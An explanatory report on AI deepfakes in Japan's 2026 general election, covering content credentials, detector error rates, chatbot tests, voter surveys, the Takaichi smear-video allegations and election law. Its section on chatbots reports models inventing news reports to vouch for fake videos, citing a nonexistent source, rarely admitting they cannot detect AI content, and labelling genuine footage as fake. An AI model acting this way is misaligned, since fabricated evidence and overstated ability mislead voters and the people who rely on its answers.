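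C2PA content credentials, named after the industry coalition that wrote the standard, are signed statements attached to a file, such as which tool created it and what edits followed. The software that makes the file computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the hash and statements with a secret key. A reader's software checks the signature and recomputes the hash, which will differ if someone has changed the file since. A valid credential therefore ties the statements to that exact file and to whoever signed them, though the signer could have lied.

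This record can be lost because it is stored separately from the pixels. A screen recording doesn't copy it, and social media platforms usually discard it when they re-encode an upload. GMOブランドセキュリティ found that much of the material it had collected from the 2026 election had lost its metadata, the descriptive information stored in a file, and attributed this to re-encoding. Videos from OpenAI's Sora had both C2PA data and a visible watermark, as TechNewsWorld describes, but free online tools could remove the watermark, so a Sora clip could reach a Japanese voter with neither.

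Originator Profile, a Japanese project, identifies who published content, not the tool that made it. An independent body verifies a news organisation or advertiser, which then signs its web content, and software in the reader's browser confirms the signature. The project's research partnership exhibited at the internal affairs ministry's (総務省) March showcase of technology against false information, *令和7年度 インターネット上の偽・誤情報等への対策技術の開発・実証事業 成果発信イベント* (2026). The Alliance could have signed a page showing its real logo using this system, but a signature on a web page doesn't carry over to a video that someone downloads and posts elsewhere.

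In all three systems, a missing mark doesn't show whether a video is genuine. The forger may have used a tool that adds no mark, or someone may have removed it, and most genuine footage has none either. A mark that is present may not show how much AI changed. On the night of the American midterm elections in November 2026, the journalist Olivia Reingold posted a photograph from a Democratic event in Michigan. SynthID Detector reported that an OpenAI tool had created or edited it. Reingold explained that she had only used ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen the picture. The detector was right, but its result would have been the same if ChatGPT had invented the whole scene. Even this edit had distorted some of the objects in the picture.

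### Automated detectors and the base-rate problem

Other software looks for statistical traces of AI generation and needs no watermark. These detectors do well on test collections similar to their training data but much worse on what people share online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, as well as audio and images, that had circulated in 2024 on 88 websites in 52 languages. They scored detectors on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of fake from genuine and 0.5 means guessing. Leading open-source video detectors scored 50 per cent lower than in older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

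Evidence from 2026 elections supports this but does not include error rates. In Brazil, a study by the fact-checking agency Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June. Detection tools frequently failed to identify them, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). GMOブランドセキュリティ had an AI company, NABLAS, analyse its Japanese material and concluded that outsiders could not yet reliably identify AI fakes. It considered visible watermarks the most accurate sign available, but they are little help if a forger removes them.

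High advertised accuracy can also hide many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 election clips are circulating and 200 of them are AI-made. A detector catches 90 per cent of the AI clips and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones.

- AI clips flagged: 200 × 0.90 = 180
- Genuine clips flagged: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

Of the 670 clips flagged, 490, or 73 per cent, are genuine campaign videos, and a platform that labelled every flagged clip would wrongly label them all. The detector is fairly accurate on each clip, but genuine clips outnumber fakes by 49 to 1, so even rare mistakes on genuine clips produce most of the flags.

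The same detector is far more useful on a clip that someone has reason to doubt. If fact-checkers send it 200 clips and half are fake, it flags 90 fakes and 5 genuine clips, so about 95 per cent of its warnings are correct. A flag on the logo video would therefore have been stronger evidence of a fake after a search for press coverage had found nothing than before the search.

Detection companies rarely publish their error rate on genuine clips that platforms have compressed and cropped, although that figure matters most for this calculation. Pangram reports 99.96 per cent accuracy in a test with 1,200 AI-generated images. Furuta points out that this is the company's own figure and that heavy cropping can distort the result.

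### Why chatbots are poor judges of video

Komine and Hamada (2026) reported in *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* that a growing number of voters were using generative AI to help decide how to vote. It was natural to ask it about a suspicious video as well.

A test published less than three weeks before the election shows why it was risky to ask a chatbot whether the video was real. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, used Sora to make 20 videos of claims known to be false. They used a free tool to remove the watermark from a copy of each video, then uploaded both versions to three chatbots. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, for a total of 40 questions per chatbot for each version. An answer counted as a failure if the chatbot treated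 the video as real or declined to judge.

| Chatbot | Failures without watermark | Failures with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% |

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's January 2026 newsletter reported the test to Japanese readers with a warning about the coming election, but it mistakenly gave the error rates on watermarked videos as success rates. It said Grok got 30 per cent of these videos right and ChatGPT 7.5 per cent. The correct figures were 70 per cent for Grok and 92.5 per cent for ChatGPT.

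The chatbots mostly relied on the watermark to identify AI-generated videos. Without it, they sometimes offered false evidence that a video was real, such as news reports that supposedly confirmed an invented arrest. Even with the watermark present, Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", which doesn't exist. OpenAI acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT mentioned this in only 2.5 per cent of tests.

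The test used only 20 videos, and asking two questions about each does not make 40 independent cases. All the videos were fake, so a chatbot that answered "AI-generated" every time would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how often chatbots wrongly reject genuine footage.

Later tests of chatbots had mixed results. From February 2026, Full Fact routinely asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about the claims it was checking. Their errors included calling AI-generated political banners real and a fake council poster official, which is very close to accepting a fake party logo. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. But a chatbot can reject a well-known false story by finding articles about it, and it has much less to find when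 a clip is new and nobody has written about it.

### The rally footage and the liar's dividend

Grok also made the opposite mistake during the Japanese campaign, when it called an authentic video of a large rally crowd, posted by a candidate, AI-generated. The Decoder reported this in its summary of the Japan Times article, which does not name the candidate. A false claim that footage of a crowd at an Alliance street speech was AI-made also circulated. Voters (2026) shows that most respondents in a Toyo University survey who had encountered the claim believed it. The two cases may concern the same footage.

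The Decoder connects the rally case to the liar's dividend, a term law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced for the advantage liars gain once people know convincing fakes exist. Anyone caught on camera can then dismiss the recording as AI. Donald Trump similarly claimed in 2024 that an authentic photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI.

The Japanese case differs in that no one is known to have lied. A chatbot made an error, and the candidate's opponents could cite what looked like a neutral technical verdict, while the candidate had to prove that the crowd was real. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Grok reportedly told users that a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café was a deepfake. Netanyahu had released it to counter rumours of his death. Grok's answer reportedly deepened the doubts, according to AI Incident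 Database's *インシデント 1495*, although Reuters had confirmed where and when the video was filmed.

Sometimes nobody can yet tell whether a denial is honest. Before Nepal's March 2026 election, a video appeared to show Balendra Shah, a former mayor of Kathmandu, shoving a member of his own party. Shah said it was AI-generated. The Sasakawa newsletter noted that experts had apparently not settled the matter. His denial alone could not show whether he was the victim of a fake or was benefiting from the liar's dividend by dismissing real footage as fake.

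Genuine footage needs the same checks as a suspected fake. For a rally, the best evidence is other people's recordings that show the same banners and buildings from other angles. A forger can easily produce one convincing clip of a crowd, but would find it much harder to plant matching clips on dozens of strangers' phones. The candidate can also provide the original camera file.

### Whether training people to look for errors helps

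Without help, people are barely better than chance at recognising fakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of about 57 per cent for video, with a margin of error that included 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing. Most of the experiments used older face-swapping methods, so people may be less accurate with videos made by current generators.

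Lists of warning signs are a popular way to help people spot fake videos, and Somoray and Miller (2023) tested one. They gave some of their 454 participants a list of visual clues, such as unusually smooth skin, then showed everyone ten real and ten fake videos. Participants classified about 61 per cent correctly, and those with the list did no better than the rest. The list did not make people more confident either, which is evidence against the fear that such advice automatically makes people overconfident. But both groups overestimated how well they had judged individual videos.

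More active training has had better results. In the studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed, measures such as practice with feedback and help from AI tools raised average accuracy to about 65 per cent. Gray and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes of training on typical errors in AI-generated faces, including odd hairlines and the wrong number of teeth. Accuracy rose from 31 to 51 per cent among ordinary participants, which is still only about as good as guessing, and from 41 to 64 per cent among people exceptionally good at recognising faces. The experiment used still images from one older type of generator.

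Teaching people to spot errors can still help. An obvious error can stop someone from sharing a clip within seconds, long before a fact-check appears, and few voters will trace everything they see to its first post. Kamali and colleagues (2025), who have written a guide to such errors, found in an experiment with 50,444 participants that people judged images more accurately when they looked at them for longer. A list of clues may be useful simply because it slows people down. Full Fact also offers guides to spotting AI content, but advises readers to consider first whether material comes from a verifiable and trustworthy source.

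Japanese teaching material puts more emphasis on checking sources. Tsuyoshi Fujii's lesson plan for high schools, published in Voters, has pupils compare several reports, find the original source and identify who is publishing. They may use generative AI for leads but must do the final check themselves. Looking for visual errors is not one of the plan's main steps. The JFC uses prebunking, which teaches people to recognise recurring tricks before they meet them. Its September 2026 guide to false claims in local elections begins with fake images and videos of candidates, including invented posters.

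Most of the evidence supports teaching people that a visible error is a good reason to doubt a clip, but that finding none is no reason to trust it. People who learn only the first half of that rule will be the easiest to fool with a fake that has no visible errors. A check such as looking up a party's logo on its own website takes about as long as studying a shadow, and it will work just as well on the next generation of fakes.

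## How AI fakes spread in the election and who believed them

The logo video was one of many AI fakes in the campaign, and several others are much better documented. The dancing video drew more than 1.6 million views on X, according to The Star. It altered one of the plain, formal television broadcasts in which Japanese parties address voters, so the two speakers were real and only their dancing was fake.

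A YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics collected nearly six million views, The Decoder reported. Fabricated street interviews also imitated ordinary voters, showing supposed passers-by backing a candidate. Millions of people saw AI-made videos of this kind, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election*, which doesn't name the candidate. The page belongs to a database in which AI summarises press reports, so its details deserve some caution.

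View counts measure plays, and one person can play a clip several times or scroll past it after a few seconds. They also don't measure belief. Few people can have thought that two veteran politicians danced in an official broadcast. A fake street interview is easier to believe because it looks like ordinary evening news. The logo video was closer to the fake interviews in believability, since new parties do unveil logos.

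### Satire, profit and political attack

The dancing video is easy to read as satire, because the joke works only if viewers realise that the dance is fake. An "AI-generated" label therefore does little harm to satire, but it undermines a clip meant to damage a party, because viewers no longer take the clip as evidence. People who make clips for advertising money need viewers, but don't need them to believe the clips or vote a particular way.

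An account's other posts are usually the best guide to its owner's motive. An owner who mainly wants money tends to switch politicians and topics as they become popular, while a political attacker stays with the same target even when few people watch. Many owners have both motives, since people can also earn money by attacking a party they dislike. Nobody can apply this test to the logo video until the original account is found.

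The money comes from the platforms. YouTube gives the owners of larger channels a share of its advertising revenue, and TikTok pays popular creators for views of clips longer than a minute. In simplified form, a creator earns

income = views ÷ 1,000 × payment per thousand views

The payment depends on the audience and the advertisers. At an assumed 200 yen per thousand views, six million views would earn 1.2 million yen. If the owner had made 100 clips at 1,000 yen each, they would have cost 100,000 yen, and the owner would still profit if just five of them brought in all the views. Generative AI makes each clip cheaper to produce, and in this calculation the payment does not depend on whether a clip is accurate. The real income of the grandmothers channel is unknown.

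Recommendation systems add to the incentive. They typically show a new clip to a few users, then to many more if those users watch to the end, comment or share it. News On Japan's *Controversy Erupts Over Prime Minister Takaichi’s Alleged Smear Video* mentions research suggesting that people outside official campaigns make a growing share of short political videos, many of them for advertising revenue. Negative and emotional clips tend to attract more attention than positive ones.

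Britain had a larger version of the same business. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2025) summarised a study of more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels that used cheap AI tools to produce false stories about the governing Labour Party. Together the channels had 1.2 billion views, an average of just under 8 million each. Views of the Japanese grandmother videos were not far below that average.

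Shinichi Yamaguchi, a professor at the International University of Japan, wants platforms to monitor misinformation more closely and to consider suspending payments to users who spread sensational material, especially during elections. Business & Human Rights Centre includes the proposal in its digest of the Japan Times article. Suspending payments for all election videos would spare platforms from judging each clip, but legitimate news channels would lose income. Suspending them only for sensational clips would protect those channels, but platforms would have to make thousands of disputed judgements in a campaign of less than two weeks. Neither approach would deter someone who made the logo video as a joke or a political attack.

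### What 3.5 million items of election material show

GMOブランドセキュリティ and its partner NABLAS made the largest known count of AI material in the campaign. Their archive of 3.5 million items includes reposts and quotations, so the number of distinct images and videos was smaller. They used software to search the items for visible watermarks, such as the name of an AI tool in the corner of a picture.

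The companies detected no notable rise in fake AI images and videos during the campaign, but reported that the share of material with a generative AI mark grew by as much as 1.46 times. On X and Facebook, posts with AI-generated images or video tended to spread more easily.

The figure of 1.46 is less dramatic than it sounds. For each platform, the companies divided the share on a later day by the share on an earlier day, and picked the pair with the largest increase from the 55 possible pairs between 28 January and 7 February. Even if the share had only varied between 0.9 and 1.3 per cent, with no trend, a low day followed by a high one would give 1.3 ÷ 0.9, an apparent increase of 1.44 times. Comparing the average of the first few days with the average of the last few would be a fairer test.

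The search also missed any fake without a visible mark. Many of the marks it found belonged to media companies, production firms, platforms or individuals, and the report doesn't explain how these were kept out of the daily AI shares. The search would have counted the logo video only if it had a visible mark, and no description of the video mentions one.

The companies acknowledge other limits. Their data are only a snapshot, since users may have deleted or hidden posts. The companies also did not judge whether individual posts were true, and a post made with AI is not necessarily false. They left out YouTube, where the grandmothers channel found its audience.

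Both companies sell related services. GMOブランドセキュリティ protects brands against impersonation, and NABLAS exhibited with the telephone company NTT East at the internal affairs ministry's March showcase of technology against false information. Their report recommends that companies and public figures get verified badges for their accounts, which is close to GMO's own business. But they also reported finding no marked rise, which suggests they weren't trying to exaggerate the problem.

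However, the title of the JFC's explainer on AI fakes, listed in Furuta's slides, describes them as having increased sharply. The JFC was probably comparing this election with earlier ones, whereas the two companies compared days within a single campaign, so both descriptions can be correct.

Fact-checkers published 102 articles on the election, 31 of them by the JFC, but could examine only a small part of what circulated. Many of the articles were not about AI. The JFC's checks also covered statements by candidates and unsupported claims of election fraud. The centre had grown from about 10 items a month at its founding to more than 40, including videos, so 31 on one election took up much of its capacity. These totals don't show how many fakes circulated, because editors choose what to check. In September, after the general election, the JFC reported that defamatory and one-sided AI deepfakes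 were spreading in the election for governor of Okinawa.

### Who believed the campaign's false claims

The best evidence about belief comes from an online survey of voters that Morihiro Ogasawara, a professor at Toyo University in Tokyo, ran from the night of 8 February to 10 February. Of 1,800 voters aged 18 to 79, 1,793 gave valid responses, according to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026). Ogasawara asked about five confirmed cases of false information, and 921 people, or 51 per cent, had seen or heard at least one. Jiji published the misperception rate, which is the share of people who saw or heard a false claim and believed it, for three of the five claims.

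| False claim | Misperception rate |
|---|---|
| Condominium prices rose because foreigners bought flats as investments | 89.6% |
| Tetsuo Saito said that some things are more important than people | about 73% |
| Abolishing the Children and Families Agency would pay for tax cuts | about 73% |

The condominium claim was also the best known, and about a quarter of all respondents had come across it. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, described a fourth claim, that real footage of crowds at opposition candidates' speeches was made with AI. Neither outlet identified the fifth claim.

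The logo video is not among the four known claims, and it is unlikely to have been the fifth, because Ogasawara used confirmed cases and no fact-check of the video is known. None of the four is known to have come from an AI-made video, and the only one that concerns AI is a false claim that genuine footage was faked. The survey therefore shows how readily voters accepted false claims in general, but not how many believed the logo video or the dancing video. The result for Saito's supposed remark at least suggests that many voters would accept a damaging story about him.

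Jiji also gave figures for where people had met the claims.

| Where people met a false claim | Share who named it | Misperception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 32.7% | 84.9% |
| Conversations with friends and family | not published | 82.4% |
| News websites and apps | 22.7% | 80.3% |
| Social media | 20.0% | not published, but not among the three highest |

Television may have had the highest misperception rate because people met different claims there than in other media, not because it made them more gullible. Suppose that 70 per cent of the encounters on television concerned condominium prices, which had a misperception rate of 89.6 per cent, and the rest concerned claims with a rate of 73 per cent. Even if the medium had no effect, television's overall rate would be 0.7 × 89.6 + 0.3 × 73, or 84.6 per cent, which is very close to the real figure. A medium where only 30 per cent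 of encounters concerned condominium prices would have a rate of 78 per cent.

Ogasawara nevertheless thinks television news may have helped spread false information. He told NHK that claims from candidates' speeches and social media posts had probably spread without verification. He wants broadcasters to report fact-check results carefully. A broadcaster that quotes a candidate accurately can still pass on a false claim, and viewers may trust the claim more because they heard it on the news.

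A second Japanese survey, Chuo University's *偽・誤情報の判別に知識および認知的熟慮が及ぼす影響* (2026), found that people who watched television news tended to be better at judging false information. This result is more favourable to television than Ogasawara's, but the two are compatible, because the Chuo survey compared people with different viewing habits, while Ogasawara asked where people had met particular claims. Regular viewers may be better informed overall and still believe the false claims they see on television.

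In the Chuo survey, younger people who relied on the internet for information encountered false claims more often. People who felt anxious about society or alienated from politics encountered more of them and were more likely to believe them. Surprisingly, people with a stronger critical-thinking attitude were more inclined to think that a false claim might be true. The researchers suggest that such people may remember more of what they see, and that looking for different views and supporting evidence can lead them to more false information.

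### Why reports of the survey disagree

Jiji reported that about 80 per cent of the people who came across false information believed it, while NHK put the figure at more than 65 per cent. Neither outlet explains the difference, and the university's own account of the results could not be found.

NHK's "more than 65 per cent" may be a minimum, meaning that at least that share of the people who came across each of the five claims believed it. Jiji's 80 per cent would then be an overall figure, which the widely known condominium claim raised.

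Alternatively, one outlet may have counted people, while the other counted each encounter with a false claim. For example, 100 people might each encounter two false claims, with 50 believing both, 30 believing one and 20 believing neither. Then 80 per cent of the people would have believed at least one claim, but the group would have believed the claim in only 130 of its 200 encounters, or 65 per cent.

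The published rates fit 65 per cent better as a minimum than as an average. If it were the average for the five claims, counted equally, the two whose rates Jiji did not report would have to average about 45 per cent, far below the other three.

Both figures depend on respondents' memory. Some people may have wrongly believed they had come across a claim before the survey. Researchers can estimate this error by including an invented claim and counting how many people "remember" it, but neither news report mentions such a check. Volunteers for online surveys may also differ from other voters, particularly in how much time they spend online.

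Earlier Japanese surveys produced lower rates. The Japan Times article about the logo video cited a 2024 study in which 51.5 per cent of people believed false news. The figure probably comes from Yamaguchi's research for *偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* (2024), a report by GLOCOM, an institute of the International University of Japan. A newer government survey of 2,820 people aged 15 and over covered 15 false items. On average, 47.7 per cent of those who had come across an item thought it true or probably true, according to *偽・誤情報を信じた人 47.7％に 総務省調査結果* (2025). Another 26.7 per cent thought it false or probably false, and 25.6 per cent were undecided. About a quarter of the people who had come across false information had passed it on.

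The surveys covered different claims and may have offered different answer choices, so they don't show that belief in false information rose from about half to 80 per cent in a year. Leaving undecided people out of the government survey raises its misperception rate to 47.7 ÷ (47.7 + 26.7), or 64 per cent. It is unclear from reports on Ogasawara's survey whether respondents could choose a neutral answer. If they couldn't, that alone might explain much of the difference.

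### Accusations about who made the fakes

The most serious accusation about political videos in this election concerns Takaichi's own campaign team, and it remains unproven. In late April 2026 the weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun began to report that her first state-paid secretary, Tsuyoshi Kinoshita, had commissioned videos against her rivals. It alleged that he asked the entrepreneur Ken Matsui for hundreds of AI-generated videos, according to *Dirty tricks*, an article from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. The alleged targets included rivals in the 2025 LDP leadership race and opposition candidates in the February election. Some videos called Shinjiro Koizumi, a leadership candidate, "incapable" and a "puppet of hereditary politics", according to The Star's *Japan PM Takaichi denies online smear campaign against opponents by her camp* (2026).

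Takaichi denied the report. Jiji Press' *Japan PM Takaichi Denies Sharing Defamatory Videos on Rivals* reports that she told parliament on 8 May that her staff had said they did not share negative information or videos about other candidates. She also said that neither she nor her secretaries were acquainted with the man who supposedly produced the videos. He then said on YouTube that he had been in contact with one of the secretaries. An Asahi Shimbun reporter asked her about the contradiction the next day, according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office. Yoichi Takahashi (2026), a columnist for the news site J-CAST, cites a Kyodo News report that the head of an IT company had made negative videos after the secretary consulted him.

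In early June the magazine released audio it presented as an online conversation between the secretary and the video maker. Takaichi listened to it and told parliament that the voice sounded higher and more articulate than her secretary's, News On Japan reported. On 22 June she acknowledged in writing that an earlier answer to parliament had been wrong, according to *Shimbun Akahata*'s *高市陣営の中傷動画* (2026). A lawmaker from the Japanese Communist Party, which publishes *Akahata*, had requested the reply. In a Kyodo poll from the same week, 49.7 per cent of respondents were dissatisfied with her explanation and 38.9 per cent thought she had explained enough, according to Xinhua's *Japan PM faces backlash after saying smear video questions cut into work* (2026).

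In a written statement to the lower house budget committee on 22 July, Kinoshita denied creating or spreading defamatory videos or asking the man to make them, but admitted that the two had met online. Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi's Secretary Denies Creating Defamatory Videos* (2026) adds that he could not confirm whether the published recording came from that meeting, or whether he had been in contact with the man before the February election. Xinhua's *Japanese PM Takaichi submits statement over smear video scandal, criticized for denial* (2026) reports that he found no record of the emails he had allegedly sent during the campaign and did not recall them. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and China was in an open dispute with Takaichi, so its selection of her critics calls for caution. Jiji independently reported the denial and the admission.

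The Alliance, by then led by Junya Ogawa, demanded that Kinoshita testify in parliament. No later ruling or parliamentary finding on the allegations is known. The allegations still rest mainly on the magazine's material and the video maker's account, though the secretary has admitted to a meeting, which contradicts Takaichi's original claim that the two men did not know each other.

None of these reports mentions the logo video. The opposition targets they name are Katsuya Okada and Yukio Edano, both Alliance candidates, not Noda or Saito. The magazine alleged that there were hundreds of videos and the reports describe only a few, so a connection is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

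Other AI fakes targeted Takaichi. Around 400 China-linked accounts used generative AI to produce and spread disinformation about her during the election, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election*. The accounts coordinated to post AI-generated images. The page is an AI-written summary from the same database as the one on street interviews. It gives no audience figures, so the posts may have reached millions of people or almost nobody.

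### Whether the fakes changed votes

To show that the logo video changed votes, researchers would need to know who saw it and how those people would otherwise have voted. A survey after the election isn't enough, because people who already disliked the Alliance were probably more likely to see a video attacking it and to believe it. A survey could therefore show that viewers voted against the party even if the video had not influenced any of them.

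A randomised experiment solves this problem because it randomly assigns who sees the material. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes one from the 2024 American campaign, with 4,716 participants aged 18 to 45. The researchers encouraged some of them to follow political video creators and rewarded them through quizzes for doing so. A placebo group was similarly encouraged to follow five creators who posted almost nothing political, which separated the effect of political content from the effect of more time on social media. Following progressive-minded creators increased political engagement and moved policy attitudes to the left. Participants followed these creators over a sustained period, so a single clip would probably have much less influence.

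Small effects also require very large experiments. Suppose that a share p of voters would support the Alliance without seeing the video, and that researchers want to detect a change of d. By the usual standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

2 × 7.84 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people. With p at 0.18, roughly the Alliance's share of the proportional vote, and d at 0.01, or one percentage point, the answer is about 23,100 people per group. An experiment with as many participants as Ogasawara's survey, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only a change of about five points.

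A smaller experiment, *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), by Dobber and colleagues, found that people thought less of a politician after watching a deepfake that showed him in a bad light, but their opinion of his party hardly changed. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites this work as evidence that deepfakes can harm politicians, and warns that tailoring them to particular audiences could increase the damage. If the same pattern held in Japan, the logo video would have hurt Noda and Saito more than the Alliance. The pattern might not hold there because the video was about the party's emblem.

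Even a measured change of opinion is weak evidence about votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could persuade people to act as well as to change their views, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Providing information helped to change attitudes, but there was no evidence that it drove behaviour. The study tested persuasion by language models, so its results apply to a short fake video only by analogy. They are still a good reason not to assume that a drop in a politician's popularity means lost votes.

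The size of a video's audience also limits how many votes it can change. If each of the dancing video's 1.6 million views came from a different voter, and one viewer in 100 abandoned the Alliance because of it, the party would have lost 16,000 votes in an election in which more than 50 million people voted. That could matter in a very close constituency if the viewers were concentrated there, but it would barely change the national result. The logo video's view count is unknown, so its effect can't be estimated in the same way.

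*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfake images reached few people and came from accounts with little visibility. Highly realistic ones were rare but drew more engagement than most other types of political deepfake. Many of the images that the study classed as non-political were simple logo edits or overlays. These findings suggest that a crude clip like the logo video would normally have reached few people, although the dancing video reached a large audience without being believable.

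Labelling the fakes might not have changed much. The University of Tokyo's *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026) tested video warnings on 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India. Participants rated each video's accuracy on a seven-point scale, and the study also measured how uncertain they were. Discreet AI labels like those now common on platforms did little to make viewers more alert.

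No published experiment or long-running survey is known to have followed voters in the Japanese election from seeing an AI fake to casting a ballot. Platform logs record which accounts played a clip and when, so researchers with access to them could compare viewers of the dancing video with similar users who never saw it. They would also need to know how both groups had planned to vote beforehand, which few people can recall reliably months later. The University of Tokyo researchers want platforms to disclose more data, which would allow surveys in future elections to begin before fakes spread.

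## What Japanese law said about such a video, and what changed

In February 2026 no Japanese law required anyone to label an AI-generated election video. The maker of the logo video could still have broken two older laws, one against publishing false facts about a candidate and one against defamation. A third law set out how large platforms had to handle any complaint about it. There is no known investigation, charge or removal request concerning the video.

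### Publishing false facts about a candidate

Article 235 of the Public Offices Election Act makes it a crime to publish false or distorted information about a candidate in order to prevent their election. The maximum penalty is four years in prison or a fine of 1 million yen. The article also protects people who intend to stand, so it could apply even if the video appeared before the official campaign began on 27 January. Police don't need a complaint from the candidate to investigate.

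Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the claim was false, or at least accepted that it might be. Whoever generated the logo video knew the scene was invented. It would be harder to prove that they wanted Noda and Saito to lose, because they could claim to have wanted only laughs or advertising money. If anyone identified the account, its other posts could help establish the motive.

Article 235 protects candidates, so a defence lawyer could also argue that it does not cover the emblem, which was a false claim about a party. But the video falsely showed both leaders, who were candidates, presenting the emblem. A fake showing only the emblem and the party's name would be much harder to prosecute.

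Someone who shared the video believing it was real did not commit this offence, but someone who knew it was fake and shared it to damage the two men could have, even if they had no part in making it.

### Defamation

Under Article 230 of the Penal Code, a person who damages someone's reputation by publicly alleging facts faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person intended to influence an election, but they can bring charges only if the victim files a complaint. Noda and Saito could each have filed one. The Alliance probably could have too, because Japanese courts recognise that organisations have reputations.

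Whether the video was defamatory depends on how viewers would have understood it. Supporting communism is lawful in Japan, and a red emblem alone might not damage anyone's reputation. The case for defamation would be stronger if viewers took the scene to mean that the two men secretly sided with Beijing. Truth is a defence when the allegation concerns a candidate, but someone who invented the scene could not use it.

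Prosecutors have three years to bring charges for either offence, so they could still charge the maker until early 2029. A victim of defamation must complain within six months of learning who the offender is, and that period has not started if Noda and Saito still don't know.

### Asking a platform to remove the video

The Information Distribution Platform Act took effect in April 2025. It applies its strictest rules to large services that the internal affairs ministry designates, including those of Google, Meta, TikTok and X. A person whose rights a post violates can ask the company to remove it. The company doesn't have to remove the post, but it must investigate and report its decision within seven days, although it can take longer if, for example, it decides to hear from the poster first.

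The ministry chose the seven-day limit despite objections from business. JANE (2025), an association of mostly internet companies, questioned the basis for the figure in its response to the draft rules. One apparent basis was a survey in which more than 80 per cent of people said they would not accept a platform failing to act for longer than a week.

A week is quick for a legal dispute, but this election was held only 16 days after parliament was dissolved. If the Alliance had complained on 7 February, when the Japan Times described the video, the platform could have taken until 14 February to answer, six days after the vote. To be sure of an answer by 7 February, the party would have had to complain by 31 January.

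Candidates and the parties that register them can also use a faster procedure, according to a 2025 handbook from the industry council for the platform law. A platform that deletes a lawful post risks a claim for damages from the poster. But it isn't liable if it first asks the poster to agree to the removal and the poster doesn't object within seven days. When a candidate or party complains about defamatory campaign material, the poster has only two days to object.

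The two-day limit therefore applies to the poster, not to the platform. Under the handbook, the two days start the day after the request reaches the poster. For a request that arrived on 4 February, the limit would have expired at the end of 6 February, leaving one day before the vote. For one that arrived on 7 February, it would have expired at the end of 9 February. If the poster had objected in time, the platform would have lost its protection under this procedure. Even if the poster had not replied, the platform would not have had to delete anything.

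To use the procedure, Noda or Saito would have had to prove his identity, give the video's web address, explain how it damaged his reputation and state that it was campaign material. An ordinary voter could only use the platform's own reporting button.

The procedure is also limited to material distributed between the official start of the campaign and the day before the vote, which in 2026 meant 27 January to 7 February. If the maker posted the logo video on 20 January and left it online, that post was outside the procedure. But if another user quoted it on 30 January, the quotation would count under the handbook as a new distribution within the period.

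A platform can delete a post immediately, without asking the poster, if a candidate complains and the poster has not displayed contact details. The election law already required such details from anyone campaigning against a candidate online. But the handbook accepts a social media account as contact details if people can reach its owner through it, so an anonymous account on X would normally satisfy the rule.

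A complaint might also have had different results on different platforms. According to *名誉毀損の削除、SNS大手5社の答えに差 Xは「裁判所の判断」 総務省の検討会に書面回答* (春夏冬, 2026), Google, LY Corporation (which runs LINE and Yahoo! Japan), Meta, TikTok and X gave the ministry different answers in October 2026 about how they handle defamatory posts, and X pointed to the courts' judgement. A court can order a platform to remove a post or identify its author, but even urgent proceedings often take weeks.

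### Altered copies of campaign broadcasts

The maker of the dancing video had altered an official campaign broadcast. The election law requires broadcasters to air such programmes exactly as recorded (Asia News Network, *Japan's outdated election system*, 2025), but that rule doesn't mention a viewer who downloads the programme, alters it with AI and posts the result on X. The law also sets a higher maximum penalty, five years in prison, for false statements about a candidate in a campaign broadcast, but an altered copy on social media is not the broadcast itself.

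Unnamed legal scholars reportedly said that the election law did not clearly cover altered online copies. No original report naming them or giving their reasoning has been found, so their claim can be judged only by the wording of the law. That wording supports the claim for the broadcasting rules but not for Article 235, which applies to false information in any medium. The article could clearly apply to a broadcast altered so that Noda appeared to confess to a crime. It is less clear that the article covers a silly dance, since viewers may not take the dance as a claim about something the two men really did.

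### The law of July 2026

The debate that led to the new law began with the 2024 election for governor of Hyogo, according to 竜門 (2026) in *選挙SNS法案13日成立へ 24年兵庫県知事選など発端に議論 偽情報規制、AI表示義務化 参院政治改革特別委*. The general election of February 2026 brought new complaints. Jun Azumi, a lawmaker who lost the seat he had held for three decades, said that creators seeking income from clicks had doctored an official clip of him days before the vote, according to Kwaak (2026) in *Post-election social media rhetoric unlikely to spur Japan content rule changes*.

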